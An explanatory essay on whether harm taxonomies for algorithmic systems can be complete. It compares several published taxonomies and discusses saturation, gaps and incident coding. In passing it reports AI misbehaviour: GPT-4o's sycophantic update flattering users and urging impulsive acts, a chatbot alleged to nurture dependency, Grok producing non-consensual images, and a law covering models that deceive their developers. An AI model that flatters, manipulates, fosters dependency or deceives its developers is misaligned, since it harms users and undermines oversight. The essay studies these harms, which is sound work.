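# Can the harms of algorithmic systems be listed in advance, and how are unforeseen ones found?

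## Harms, taxonomies and what the lists are used for

An algorithmic system is software that ranks, predicts, decides, generates or acts, together with the people and institutions that use it. Such systems set welfare payments, sort job applications, steer cars and hold conversations, and the harm they do ranges from a missed payment to a death. Companies, auditors and lawmakers try to anticipate that harm with harm taxonomies, lists that sort possible harms into categories. People use these lists to decide what to test, what to ask and what to report, so it matters in practice whether a list can ever be complete and how people find the harms it leaves out.

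A ChatGPT update from spring 2025 illustrates the difficulty. On April 25 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind the chatbot, and three days later began withdrawing it because it had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. No pre-release test tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed it for a while and the company's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. OpenAI researchers were also studying emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who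 tried it liked it, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

OpenAI's researchers had listed unhealthy reliance on a chatbot as a possible harm, but it was not on the list used by the people who approved releases. Six months later, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company announced that it was adding emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models.

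### Harm, risk, pathway, incident

A harm is an actual setback to the interests of people, groups, society or the environment. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes a case in Arkansas, where a programme under Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, paid for home care for people with disabilities. The state introduced an algorithm to calculate each person's hours of care from a health questionnaire. Many people lost a large part of their care although their health had not changed. The software mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and it miscalculated the hours of more than 19% of beneficiaries. Neither the agency nor the vendor noticed the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. The algorithmic system here includes the questionnaire and the agency as well as the code, and the harm is the loss of care.

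Definitions of harm vary. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) defines harms as "adverse lived experiences" that result from a system's deployment and operation. Read strictly, that excludes a setback the victim never notices, such as missing out on a flat she would have rented had the advertisement reached her. The paper's categories are broader than its definition, and include both housing advertisements and polluted rivers. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) also counts some potential harms as "AI harm".

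Potential harms are better called risks. A risk combines the chance of a harm with how bad the harm would be. For example, Hoffmann and Frase describe the "snow-blindness" of self-driving cars, whose sensors and models get worse at finding lanes and obstacles in bad weather. This is a risk even if no car has yet hit anyone in the snow.

A pathway is the causal route by which a system produces a harm, and it need not involve a malfunction. Chicago's police began using ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that listens for gunfire, in 2016. According to Hoffmann's account of a 2024 evaluation, the alerts led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice the level before deployment. Officers answering alerts were not free for emergency calls, so police reached those calls later and made fewer arrests. A developer who tested only whether the microphones could tell a gunshot from a firework would not have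 found this harm.

An incident is an event in which a system caused harm, and a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Hoffmann and Frase imagine a self-driving car that cannot see a red light when the sun stands at a certain angle:

- The car runs the light and injures a pedestrian. This is an incident.
- The car runs the light and the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second. This is a near miss.
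- The car runs the light at an empty crossing. Hoffmann and Frase do not count this as a near miss, since nobody was in imminent danger. They file it as a "harm issue", a sign that harm could plausibly follow another day.

Definitions of an AI incident differ. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports, includes near misses, while the definition used by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, requires that harm has occurred. Some harms also occur without an incident. Hoffmann mentions the energy that AI consumes and the effect of AI companions on human relationships, neither of which is usually an event that can be dated.

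### One taxonomy in hand

The list by Shelby and colleagues is useful because it covers algorithmic systems in general, not just one kind of model. They compiled it from 172 articles and frameworks, most of them academic computing research, and stopped searching when further papers yielded no new themes. The list has five categories and twenty sub-types.

| Category | Sub-types |
|---|---|
| Representational | Stereotyping, demeaning, erasing or alienating social groups; denying people the chance to identify themselves; treating social categories as natural and fixed |
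| Allocative | Opportunity loss; economic loss |
| Quality-of-service | Alienation; increased labour; loss of service or benefit |
| Interpersonal | Loss of agency or control; technology-facilitated violence; diminished health and well-being; privacy violations |
| Social system | Information, cultural, political and civic, macro socio-economic, and environmental harms |

Representational harms arise from how a system portrays people. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that online advertisements containing the word "arrest" came up more often in searches for Black-identifying first names than for white-identifying ones. This demeans the people concerned even if none of them loses a job or a loan. Harms are allocative when a system withholds information, opportunities or resources from people, as when advertisers target housing ads by race and leave some people with fewer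 homes to choose from.

Quality-of-service harms occur when a product works worse for some groups than for others. One study of speech recognition measured a word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Some people whose speech is recognised less accurately change how they talk to get a usable response, and this effort is the "increased labour" in the table.

The interpersonal category covers harm that occurs through relationships between people. Shelby and colleagues quote the case of a woman whose controlling former partner kept turning up where she was. One day her car's air conditioning went off while she was driving, and the car company's support line helped her discover that a second person was connected to the car's app. Social system harms are the largest in scale, and often no single event causes them. They include the spread of misinformation through recommender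 systems and the water that server farms use.

The categories are less distinct than they look in the table, as Shelby and colleagues acknowledge. Alienation appears under two headings. Being run over by a self-driving car counts as an interpersonal harm, because collisions caused by algorithms are listed under "diminished health and well-being". One system can also cause several types of harm. The Dutch tax authority used a fraud-prediction model that led it to wrongly accuse thousands of families of cheating on childcare benefits, which pushed households into debt. The model treated a second nationality as a sign of high risk, so immigrant families were disproportionately accused. Hoffmann and Frase code this as two harms, financial loss and differential treatment.

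Unhealthy attachment to a chatbot also fits, roughly, under health and well-being or under loss of agency. Shelby and colleagues mention emotional manipulation as a source of harm. A developer who consulted the taxonomy in April 2025 would have found a category for the problem, but no description specific enough to turn into a test.

### Taxonomies of causes and taxonomies of harms

Some lists that look like harm taxonomies classify the reasons systems go wrong. The quickest way to see the difference is to classify one event by its harm and then by its cause.

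A Palestinian man posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. The site's automatic translation turned this into "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, by Pittaras and McGregor, uses the case to demonstrate their Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy. They label the system's goal as "Translation" and list its methods as a neural network and distributional learning. They give the causes of failure as "Limited Training Data" and "Distributional Bias", a skew in the training data. News reports rarely give technical causes, so annotators infer many such labels from similar cases and mark each label as "known" or "potential".

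None of those labels refers to an arrest. The taxonomy of Shelby and colleagues puts wrongful arrest under political and civic harms, so the event would be classified there, but that label would not show that translation software was involved. The cause labels suggest adding Arabic training data, while the harm label suggests changing what police do with a machine translation before they detain someone.

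An incident's cause and its harm need separate codes. The same flaws in the training data could also have produced a bad recipe, and wrongful arrests have other causes. Hoffmann counts at least eleven incidents in the AI Incident Database in which faulty facial recognition led to a wrongful arrest. Her own taxonomy lists six pathways to harm. Three are intentional (systems designed to harm, misuse, and attacks on systems) and three are unintentional (AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", where a working system does damage because of the setting it operates in, as in Chicago). In a random sample of 200 incidents, she linked 89 to AI failures. That figure describes how the harm in the database came about and doesn't show how many people lost money or died.

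A scheme that its users treat as a harm taxonomy can partly classify causes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) places the domain taxonomy of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of AI risks, in the harm family. But in the AI Incident Database, *Incident 4*, which concerns the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, carries the MIT code "Lack of capability or robustness", which describes the car. *Incident 1192* (2025) concerns Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16. His parents allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT's design nurtured dependency and that its safeguards failed. The MIT code there is "Overreliance and unsafe use". Both codes are reasonable, but neither shows that someone died, so they can't be used to count deaths. The MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* addresses this by separately coding incidents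 by ten types of harm and scoring severity from 1 to 5.

### What depends on the lists

The most direct use of these lists is in testing before release. In its procedure for sensitive conversations, OpenAI maps out the types of potential harm before measuring anything. Once emotional reliance was a category, OpenAI included a test set for it in an addendum to the GPT-5 safety report. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations, an automated grader rated 97% of the updated model's responses compliant, compared with 50% for the previous version.

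Nobody could have produced those figures in April, when there was no agreed description of what to count, and they are only as reliable as that description. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as it refines its taxonomies, and the clinicians who rated responses on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. A 97% score means that the model's answers match OpenAI's definition of a good answer. The score does not measure whether fewer people end up dependent on the chatbot.

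Impact assessments use lists more loosely. An impact assessment is a study of whom a system will affect and how, ideally done before an organisation commits to it. The EU's AI Act requires one on fundamental rights for some uses. Starbucks could have benefited from one before it gave its stores a scheduling algorithm that matched shifts to predicted customer traffic. The software worked as intended, but staff got constantly changing shifts at short notice and weekly hours that varied widely. An assessor whose checklist covered accuracy, bias and privacy could have approved it. To catch the problem, someone had to think of asking whether workers would still be able to predict their income. Consulting the workers would probably have done more good than a longer checklist. Shelby and colleagues say that a taxonomy like theirs helps people look systematically but can also "divert attention away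 from other possible harms".

The lists also shape the historical record, because people who code incidents choose from the listed categories and later researchers count those choices. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that 214 incidents had been coded with Hoffmann and Frase's harm taxonomy. The taxonomy singles out three types of harm that nobody can observe directly: detrimental content such as hate speech, differential treatment, and violations of rights or democratic norms. Hoffmann and Frase acknowledge that privacy violations and psychological harm also matter, but leave them as possible additions to a later edition. They had sensible reasons, including that the chosen types occur fairly often and are relatively easy to judge. Still, a researcher who used those codes to find out how often chatbots cause psychological harm would get no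 answer, and might wrongly conclude that such harm is rare.

Finally, legislators use lists of harms to decide which events companies must report. The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", which Sidhu and colleagues describe as limited to certain harms that have already occurred: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. California's law on frontier models also covers a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, which may happen before anyone is injured. Neither law would easily cover a person who has given up her friends for a chatbot but is otherwise in good health.

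## What a complete list of harms would be

Someone who has given up her friends for a chatbot fits into the taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues, under diminished health and well-being. A product tester would need a narrower category than that, an engineer would want to know how the attachment formed, and she herself may deny that anything is wrong. All of them could ask whether the list is complete and mean different things. The word can stand for at least four claims:

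- Logical completeness: every harm fits some category.
- Informative completeness: every harm fits a category narrow enough to help someone decide what to do.
- Causal completeness: the list includes every pathway by which a system could produce harm.
- Inclusive completeness: the list counts everything that anyone affected would call a harm.

A list can meet one of these standards and fail the next. Suppose a city sorts the harms of its gunshot detectors into "harm to residents" and "all other harm". Every harm fits one of those categories, but nobody could work out from them what to check. Suppose the city then switches to specific categories, such as wrongful stops, late emergency help and wasted money, and these happen to cover every harm that occurs. The list is now informative, but it doesn't include the pathway that Hoffmann described in Chicago, where alerts drew officers away from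 emergency calls. If the city adds that pathway and all the others, its list is causally complete for the harms it recognises. It would still omit the complaint of a resident who objects to living under microphones at all, whether or not they ever lead to a stop.

### Grain and residual categories

It is easy to make a list of harms logically complete. Any property divides harms into those that have it and those that don't, so every harm has a place. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) gives the deliberately useless example of a taxonomy that sorts cases by whether the day of the month is a prime number. Ending a longer list with a residual category such as "other" also gives every harm a place.

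The drawback shows when the categories get finer. The table below sorts six harms into a two-level taxonomy. The top level separates harm to people from all other harm, so it must cover every harm. The second level has four categories: injury or death, loss of liberty, loss of money, and damage to the environment.

| Harm | Top level | Second level |
|---|---|---|
| A test car killed Elaine Herzberg | People | Injury or death |
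| Police arrested a man over a mistranslated post | People | Loss of liberty |
| A fraud model pushed Dutch families into debt | People | Loss of money |
| Arkansas patients lost hours of home care | People | No category |
| A user gave up her friends for a chatbot | People | No category |
| Server farms used up water | Not people | Damage to the environment |

All six harms fit a top-level category, but only four fit a second-level one. The quickest fix is to add a second-level category called "other harm to people". Coverage, the share of harms that fit a category, then returns to 100%, but the Arkansas patients and the chatbot user share a label even though one problem requires correcting a formula and the other requires changing how a chatbot talks. Widening "injury or death" to "diminished well-being" would also cover both, but it would put a lost friendship in the same category as a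 fatal collision. Adding "loss of services" and "unhealthy attachment" keeps the categories specific, but it only guarantees a place for these six harms, and a seventh may not fit.

Real taxonomies are built the same way. Hoffmann and Frase's framework, published by the research centre CSET, first divides harm into tangible and intangible, then lists specific types such as financial loss. *Not My Voice!* (2024), a taxonomy of harms from speech generators, points out that the framework also lists "other tangible and intangible harms".

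A large "other" category is a sign that a classification may not be separating different kinds of harm. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues extracted 1,725 risks from 74 documents for *The AI Risk Repository* (2024). They sorted most of these by whether a human or an AI system was the cause, and 21% ended up under "other". Some of those risks arise from people and AI systems interacting, while others were described too vaguely in the original documents to identify a cause. A researcher studying these interactions couldn't use the label to tell the two groups apart.

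Residual categories can also grow while the list stays the same. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a taxonomy that sorts incidents by technology and was designed before the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's chatbots. Most incidents would now fall under "other", so the taxonomy would be nearly useless even though it would still be logically complete.

### TASRA: exhaustive by construction

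Critch and Russell wanted a taxonomy that was both exhaustive and useful. In his post announcing *TASRA* (2023), Critch hoped the paper would make a case for "using logically exhaustive arguments to identify risks". Their model is fault tree analysis, a method from safety engineering. An engineer starts with the event to avoid and asks a series of questions to divide up the ways it could happen. If the answers to each question cover every possibility, so do the end points of the tree.

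The event at the root of TASRA is harm at a societal scale that AI technology brings about. Five yes-or-no questions lead to six types of risk:

1. Is there a unified group, such as a company or an army, that is primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the type is "diffusion of responsibility".
2. Do the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, the harm is "bigger than expected".
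3. Do they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, it is "worse than expected".
4. Do they intend to harm anyone? If not, it is "willful indifference".
5. Are they primarily state actors? If not, it is "criminal weaponization", and if so, "state weaponization".

Every societal-scale harm from AI therefore falls into exactly one of the six types, provided that each question has a definite answer. This will remain true whatever is invented later, because it follows from the form of the questions and not from anything known about AI.

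The question about a unified group is the most valuable of the five. Critch and Russell criticise an earlier taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy because it rests on the assumption that a system's creators share one intention, which leaves no category for harm from many systems with different purposes. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from different companies interacted and cut the value of the US stock market by more than $1 trillion in minutes. Critch and Russell describe "diffusion of responsibility" as a hedge in case their other types are not exhaustive. It is therefore partly a residual category, but unlike "other", it directs an analyst to interactions between systems with different owners.

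The guarantee of exhaustiveness covers only societal-scale harm, so the death of one pedestrian falls outside the tree unless such deaths become widespread. The types also do little to distinguish the harms people suffer, since pollution, mental illness, misinformation and injustice can all come under "willful indifference".

The questions also leave room for judgement. Critch and Russell's example of criminal weaponization is an algorithm for delivery drones that someone repurposes to carry explosives. The drone's developers meant no harm, so if they are the "creators", the case falls under one of the types for unintended harm. It falls under "criminal weaponization" only if the person who modified the algorithm counts as its creator. The tree remains exhaustive because the case has a place either way, but two careful analysts could classify it differently.

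Knowing a harm's category in the tree is also not enough to know how the harm would come about. In one of the paper's fictional stories, a company tests a chatbot that gives advice about stress. The six-month trial goes well, and more than half of people in their twenties come to use the bot regularly. It often advises them to get some distance from their stressors. Whole groups of friends receive the same advice, take it more seriously for that reason, and drop out of college or quit their jobs together. The trial missed this because it did not recruit groups of friends. The harm belongs under "bigger than expected", but a developer who knew that category would still have needed to think of friends discussing the bot's advice with each other.

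### Gaps and overlaps

A taxonomy has a gap if some harm fits no category, and an overlap if some harm fits more than one. A taxonomy can have one defect without the other. The categories "death" and "non-fatal injury" don't overlap, but they leave out debt. "Harm to people", "financial harm" and "everything else" cover every harm, but a family's debt fits the first two.

*Sorting Things Out* (Bowker and Star, 1999), a study of classification systems in practice, lists consistent sorting principles, mutually exclusive categories and completeness as separate ideals. Bowker and Star had found no working system that met all three and doubted that one ever could. Even the International Classification of Diseases, which doctors use to record causes of death, mixes at least four sorting principles and leaves out diseases that are not statistically significant.

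Overlapping categories mainly make counts unreliable. If annotators must choose one category per harm, the totals depend on the annotator, and if they may choose several, the totals add up to more than the number of harms. Gaps make the search for harms less complete, because nobody tests for a harm that isn't on the list. For people who want to notice harms, a double entry is usually less serious than a gap. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) explicitly allows similar specific harms to appear under several broad types and lets annotators record as many harms per incident as they find.

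A list of harms can have overlaps or gaps, and checking for one doesn't reveal the other. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), a taxonomy of risks from AI agents at work, tests for each separately. To look for overlaps, it compared the vocabulary of its categories and found almost no similarity, with 99.9% of pairs of sub-categories below its threshold. This is limited evidence that the categories are distinct, because categories with different wording can apply to the same case. The Dutch tax authority's model, for example, caused both "financial loss" and "differential treatment", which have no word in common. To look for gaps, the paper checked whether ten established classifications contained its 15 categories. That shows what the older lists lack, but finding what the new one lacks would require checking whether it contains their categories.

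Khan and Prithula (2025), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, sort 66 types of harm into 11 categories. They imagined removing each category in turn and found that some harms would then become impossible to express. This test detects redundant categories but not missing ones, so a taxonomy whose only category was "bodily injury" would pass it. They separately tried to classify more than 1,500 recorded incidents, which is a better test for gaps.

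Some overlaps, such as the one in the Palestinian man's arrest, disappear when people list causes and harms separately. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* includes a taxonomy of harms, a taxonomy of technical causes and the two-part MIT scheme.

Combining taxonomies also gives detail with few labels. In the causal part of the MIT scheme, Slattery and colleagues record who or what caused a risk, whether it was intentional and when it arises, with three options for each. The other part has 24 subdomains, such as privacy and environmental harm. These 33 labels allow 3 × 3 × 3 × 24 = 648 combinations, so a single list with the same detail would need 648 entries. Sidhu and colleagues see no need to merge taxonomies that address different questions, but they think conflicting legal definitions of an incident need reconciling because those definitions determine what companies must do.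 Combining taxonomies still doesn't cover harms that all of them omit.

### Harms that build up

Critch and Russell mention small amounts of lead in food, which can slowly cause mental health problems even though nobody could notice the lead in any one meal. Suppose that each event sets a person back by an amount *d*, that the effects add up, and that only a setback of at least *T* counts as harm. If *d* is smaller than *T*, no single event counts as harm, but *n* events together do once *n* × *d* reaches *T*.

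A taxonomy with a category for mental health has a place for this harm, but people will miss it if they examine the wrong unit. To find something to classify, they would have to examine the people who ate the meals for years, rather than each meal. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) make this point about incident databases in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. These databases define an incident as a single event, so they are unlikely to capture slow harms, such as a loss of critical thinking across a society.

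Small harms can also add up across people. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. One of their ten cases was the chatbot Grok, which at its peak generated about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. They estimate that a single image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, but the whole pattern 4 or 5. They were able to identify the case with their criteria because they had included a step that groups incidents with a shared cause.

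Even then, the scale fit poorly. When Gomez and colleagues applied its numerical descriptions one category at a time, the deepfakes scored 3 in several categories and never reached 4, and the scale had no rule for combining scores across categories. It also had no suitable description for distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity, so the taxonomy included these harms but didn't help anyone judge how serious they were.

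Some harms do not divide into separate events. Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing conditions" for mild, continuous harm across a large population, with no clear beginning or end. The Dutch benefits scandal comes close to this. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, it is unclear when the faulty algorithm entered the process, and hard to say when the harm ended, because authorities had taken many of the families' children into foster care. Editors could record one incident or one for each family, and the choice changes any incident count that includes the scandal.

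Listing every causal pathway to harm is much harder because behaviour that is harmless once can cause harm when it is repeated a million times. Critch and Russell imagine a bot that persuades someone to spend her lunch break in Central Park, where she has a relaxing walk. If a million copies persuade a million people, the park is terribly crowded. A full list of pathways would have to include how many copies are running as well as what each one does.

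### Harms to people who never used the system

Li and colleagues analysed 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI and found that most of them harmed people who had not interacted with the system. They contrast this with an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving AI in general, the vast majority of which harmed the direct user. Neither collection is a representative sample of harms, but the difference is plausible, since generative AI makes it easy to produce fake images of other people.

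A list of harm categories can easily cover people who don't use the system. "Injury or death" covers what happened to Elaine Herzberg, although she was not using the Uber car. A list of pathways to harm is more likely to miss such people, especially if a developer writes it by following a user through a session. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), which built a taxonomy from 575,000 Reddit posts about AI harms, found people worrying that medical professionals had entered their personal data into AI tools without consent. The user in these cases is the medical professional, so a developer following the user's session would see nothing wrong.

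Such a patient may never find out. She *would* call it a harm if she knew, so inclusive completeness requires counting it, but asking her can't reveal it. People's own accounts also tend to miss diffuse harms. More than 70% of the posts in the Reddit collection concerned harm to the writer, and concentration of power came up too rarely to get a category.

### Disputed harms

About 8,500 of the posts expressed grief over the loss of an AI companion. These posts peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and initially withdrew GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. Rowe and colleagues found no direct equivalent of this harm in any expert taxonomy they reviewed. The label "diminished well-being" would cover it, but a designer would not learn from that label to give users notice or let them save their conversations.

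Someone who considers attachment to a chatbot unhealthy may see the end of that attachment as a benefit rather than a harm. One of the users objected to this view, saying it was "dismissive and reductionist" to describe people who missed the model as delusional. Both sides may have a point, because the attachment could have set back a person's interests and its sudden end could have set them back again. A company that listed only the attachment as a harm would count the model's retirement as only a benefit.

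Bowker and Star show that such boundaries change over time. American psychiatrists once classified homosexuality as an illness and stopped after gay and lesbian advocates lobbied them. British records from 1650 list grief as the cause of nine deaths. People now dispute whether AI systems can be harmed, a question that appears in only 3% of the frameworks Slattery and colleagues reviewed. A definition of harm limited to people, groups, society and the environment excludes harm to AI systems.

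The obvious way to achieve inclusive completeness is to accept every complaint. Rowe and colleagues came close to doing so. The largest category in their taxonomy, with 45% of posts, is user frustration, which includes annoyance at subscriptions. They suggest that policymakers give routine usability complaints a lower priority. That is sensible, but it means researchers are deciding which of other people's complaints matter. Some complaints also conflict. The Reddit taxonomy has a category for excessive censorship, while the MIT scheme has one for exposure to toxic content. A moderator deciding whether to delete a post cannot satisfy both complaints, even though a list can include them.

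## How harm taxonomies are compiled and how they have grown

To compile a harm taxonomy, researchers first collect descriptions of harms and then sort them into categories. Some take the descriptions from academic papers, others from older taxonomies or incident reports. Any harm missing from the collection will also be missing from the taxonomy.

### From papers to categories

Shelby and colleagues carried out a scoping review, a method for surveying the literature on a subject. In February 2022 they began searching an index of computing research for phrases such as "algorithmic harm" and "data harm". After removing duplicates, they had 85 papers. They found another 125 sources by following citations and searching the publications of non-profit and professional organisations. They dropped 38 that were off-topic or had no full text, which left 172.

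Two researchers separately read the sources and entered each description of a harm in a spreadsheet. They gave each new kind of harm a short label, called a code, and noted each time that kind came up again. They stopped looking for papers when further ones yielded no new themes, a point researchers call saturation.

Next the team merged similar codes, such as "physical harm" and "physical injury." Where a cluster of similar harms had a dominant name in the literature, the team kept that name. They repeated the clustering three times, aiming for few enough main categories that a developer who knew little about harms could use them.

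Some parts of the list lost far more detail than others. The team reduced 35 codes for representational, allocative and quality-of-service harms to 11 sub-types, or about three codes per sub-type. It reduced 134 codes for interpersonal and social system harms to nine sub-types, or about 15 codes each. Researchers already had established terms for representational and allocative harm, and the team had used both terms in its search. The list is therefore most detailed where the field had already agreed on names, though the harms there are not necessarily the most varied.

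### What saturation shows

Suppose a share *p* of the documents in a literature mention a particular harm. If a researcher reads *n* of them at random, the chance that none mentions it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a harm that 3% of documents mention, that chance is 54% after 20 documents and 5% after 100. So a long run of documents with nothing new is good evidence that the researcher has met every harm that authors in that literature often discuss. But if nobody has written about a harm, *p* is zero, and she will miss it however many documents she reads, even if it affects millions of people.

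The formula also overstates how complete real reviews are, because it assumes that reviewers pick papers at random. In practice, following citations from one paper tends to lead to others that share its vocabulary. Shelby and colleagues took one of their twenty sub-types, the representational harm of "alienating social groups", from a paper on image tagging, the only source in their collection that described it. Had they missed that paper, they could have reached saturation with nineteen sub-types and had no reason to suspect a gap.

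Saturation also depends on how finely the coder divides harms. A coder who separates humiliation from grief will keep finding new categories for longer than one who counts both as emotional harm, even if they read the same papers.

Research on a harm also lags behind the harm itself. The team finished coding in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They noted that there might be little research on actual harms from new kinds of systems, such as those that generate images or code. They also acknowledged that their sources were mostly academic, in English and Western in outlook, and that they had not covered the work of community advocates. They call it a mistake to treat the taxonomy as "a final, comprehensive list". Their stopping point supports the narrower conclusion that computing research up to mid-2022 contained few further categories at the level of detail they chose.

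### Building on older taxonomies

The MIT AI Risk Repository compiles lists of AI risks made by other people. In April 2024 Slattery and colleagues began searching for documents that classify these risks, and they eventually found 17,288 records. To avoid reading them all, they used software that put the most promising records first, based on their earlier decisions. They planned to stop once four conditions held, including a run of 50 irrelevant records and the appearance of four important papers they already knew about.

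The team met every condition except the one about the known papers. The fourth of these was still several thousand records away, which they attributed to a bug. After they switched to a different ranking model, it appeared within the first two records. They noticed the problem only because they knew which paper was missing, so the check can't detect missing papers that they don't already know about.

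The first version included 43 documents, and recommendations from experts and the public later added 31. Some of the additions were written well before the search, including *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) and *Harm to Nonhuman Animals from AI* (2023). The team also excluded documents that were not in English or that covered only one sector or one kind of risk. These rules kept the project manageable, but they excluded work by specialists who might have described a harm in more detail than anyone else.

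To turn the collected risks into categories, the team used a method called best-fit framework synthesis:

1. Choose an existing taxonomy as a starting point. For the part that sorts risks by domain, they chose *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022), by Laura Weidinger and colleagues.
2. Try to place a sample of the collected risks in its categories.
3. Look for common themes among the risks that don't fit, and add, split or reword categories to accommodate them.
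4. Repeat with more risks until all the relevant ones fit.

The 2025 version of the paper by Slattery and colleagues documents each round. Together with the later releases, it gives this history:

| Stage | Risks | Domains | Subdomains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting taxonomy | – | 6 | 20 |
| First round of coding | 100 | 7 | 24 |
| Second round | 200 | 7 | 22 |
| Third round, released August 2024 | 777 | 7 | 23 |
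| April 2025 | 1,612 | 7 | 24 |
| March 2026 | 1,725 | 7 | 24 |

The team added the seventh domain, for technical failures and safety problems, because some of the first 100 risks had no suitable place in the starting taxonomy. In the third round, the team split one subdomain in two, separating AI systems that pursue the wrong goals from AI systems with dangerous capabilities. The 24th subdomain covers "multi-agent risks", which arise when AI systems interact with one another.

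The number of subdomains fell between the first and second rounds even though the number of risks doubled. Lethal autonomous weapons, for instance, had their own subdomain for one round, and then the team grouped them with cyberattacks and other weapons. The number of subdomains therefore partly reflects how finely the team wanted to divide the subject.

The team revised the taxonomy until it fit the database well. They placed 1,506 of the 1,725 risks (87%) in a domain, and the rest lacked detail or did not meet their definition of a risk. The 87% measures only how well the taxonomy fits its source documents, so it can't show how many of the harms AI causes are covered. One person coded each risk, and nobody has yet formally tested whether outsiders would sort new risks in the same way.

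### Starting from incidents

AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies, is a public collection of incidents drawn largely from media, legal and research reports. Its taxonomy began in June 2023 with an open call, which more than 25 volunteers answered. According to *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, the volunteers surveyed about 50 people on how they used the collection. The volunteers then drafted categories from older taxonomies, human rights charters and the collection's 1,500 or more incidents, and asked outside experts to comment.

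The volunteers tested the draft by using it to annotate 39 incidents, producing more than 1,000 annotations over nine rounds between February and April 2024. Software calculated how closely the annotators agreed on each incident, and the group revised its definitions where they diverged. The resulting taxonomy has nine types of harm, divided into 69 specific harms.

With over 25 annotations per incident, this was a thorough test of whether people understood the labels in the same way, but the 39 incidents were less than 3% of the collection, too few to test coverage well. The annotators had also helped write the definitions, and the group had not yet tested the taxonomy with anyone else.

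Working from incidents has an advantage over reviewing papers, because a journalist can report a harm within days and without a name for it. But someone must still notice the harm and think it worth reporting. The volunteers expect to add mostly specific harms, though they think new broad types will almost certainly be necessary. They will have more material, as *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) puts the collection at more than 2,200 incidents.

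### Why the MIT categories have barely changed

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) lists releases in August 2024, December 2024, April 2025 and December 2025, each with new frameworks. Between the first release and March 2026 the Repository grew from 43 frameworks to 74 and gained 948 risks, but only one subdomain and no domains.

An optimist would conclude that people already know nearly all the kinds of harm. The new frameworks covered more than chatbots. Those added in December 2025 include one on robots and one on AI systems that carry out scientific experiments. If many kinds of harm were still unknown, subjects like these should have forced the team to add categories, but of all the later additions, only multi-agent risks required a new one.

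That inference requires the frameworks to be fairly independent of one another, and many are not. Of the 65 documents in the April 2025 version, 20 were narrative reviews of earlier work and 25 did not describe their method in any detail. The collection includes both the taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues and the AIAAIC taxonomy, whose compilers had consulted Shelby's. It also includes three papers by Weidinger and colleagues, one of which supplied the starting categories for the Repository's taxonomy. If a risk from that paper fits the taxonomy, that is hardly evidence that the taxonomy is complete. Slattery and colleagues warn that they have probably missed some of the risks that their sources missed.

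The frameworks differ widely, however, covering between 1 and 20 of the 24 subdomains, with an average of 8. This variety suggests that they are not simply copies of one another, but coverage is still a concern because some subdomains depend on very few documents. Multi-agent risks, for instance, appear in only 7% of the frameworks. A topic that only one or two authors have written about could easily be missing.

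The coding rules also favour existing categories. Coders assign a risk that fits several subdomains to the most relevant one, so the team adds a subdomain only when a risk fits none of them or when it decides to split an existing one. Definitions can also widen. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024) describes a plan to revise risk definitions as new frameworks come in.

The subdomain for dependence on AI shows how much one category can cover. An early draft called it "Overreliance on AI, unsafe use, and loss of social connection". The final name is "Overreliance and unsafe use", but the description includes emotional dependence, inappropriate relationships with AI systems and weakened social ties. The woman who gave up her friends for a chatbot clearly belongs there, and a loose reading would also include the people who grieved when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. If a new framework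 described that grief, the Repository would gain a risk but probably not a subdomain.

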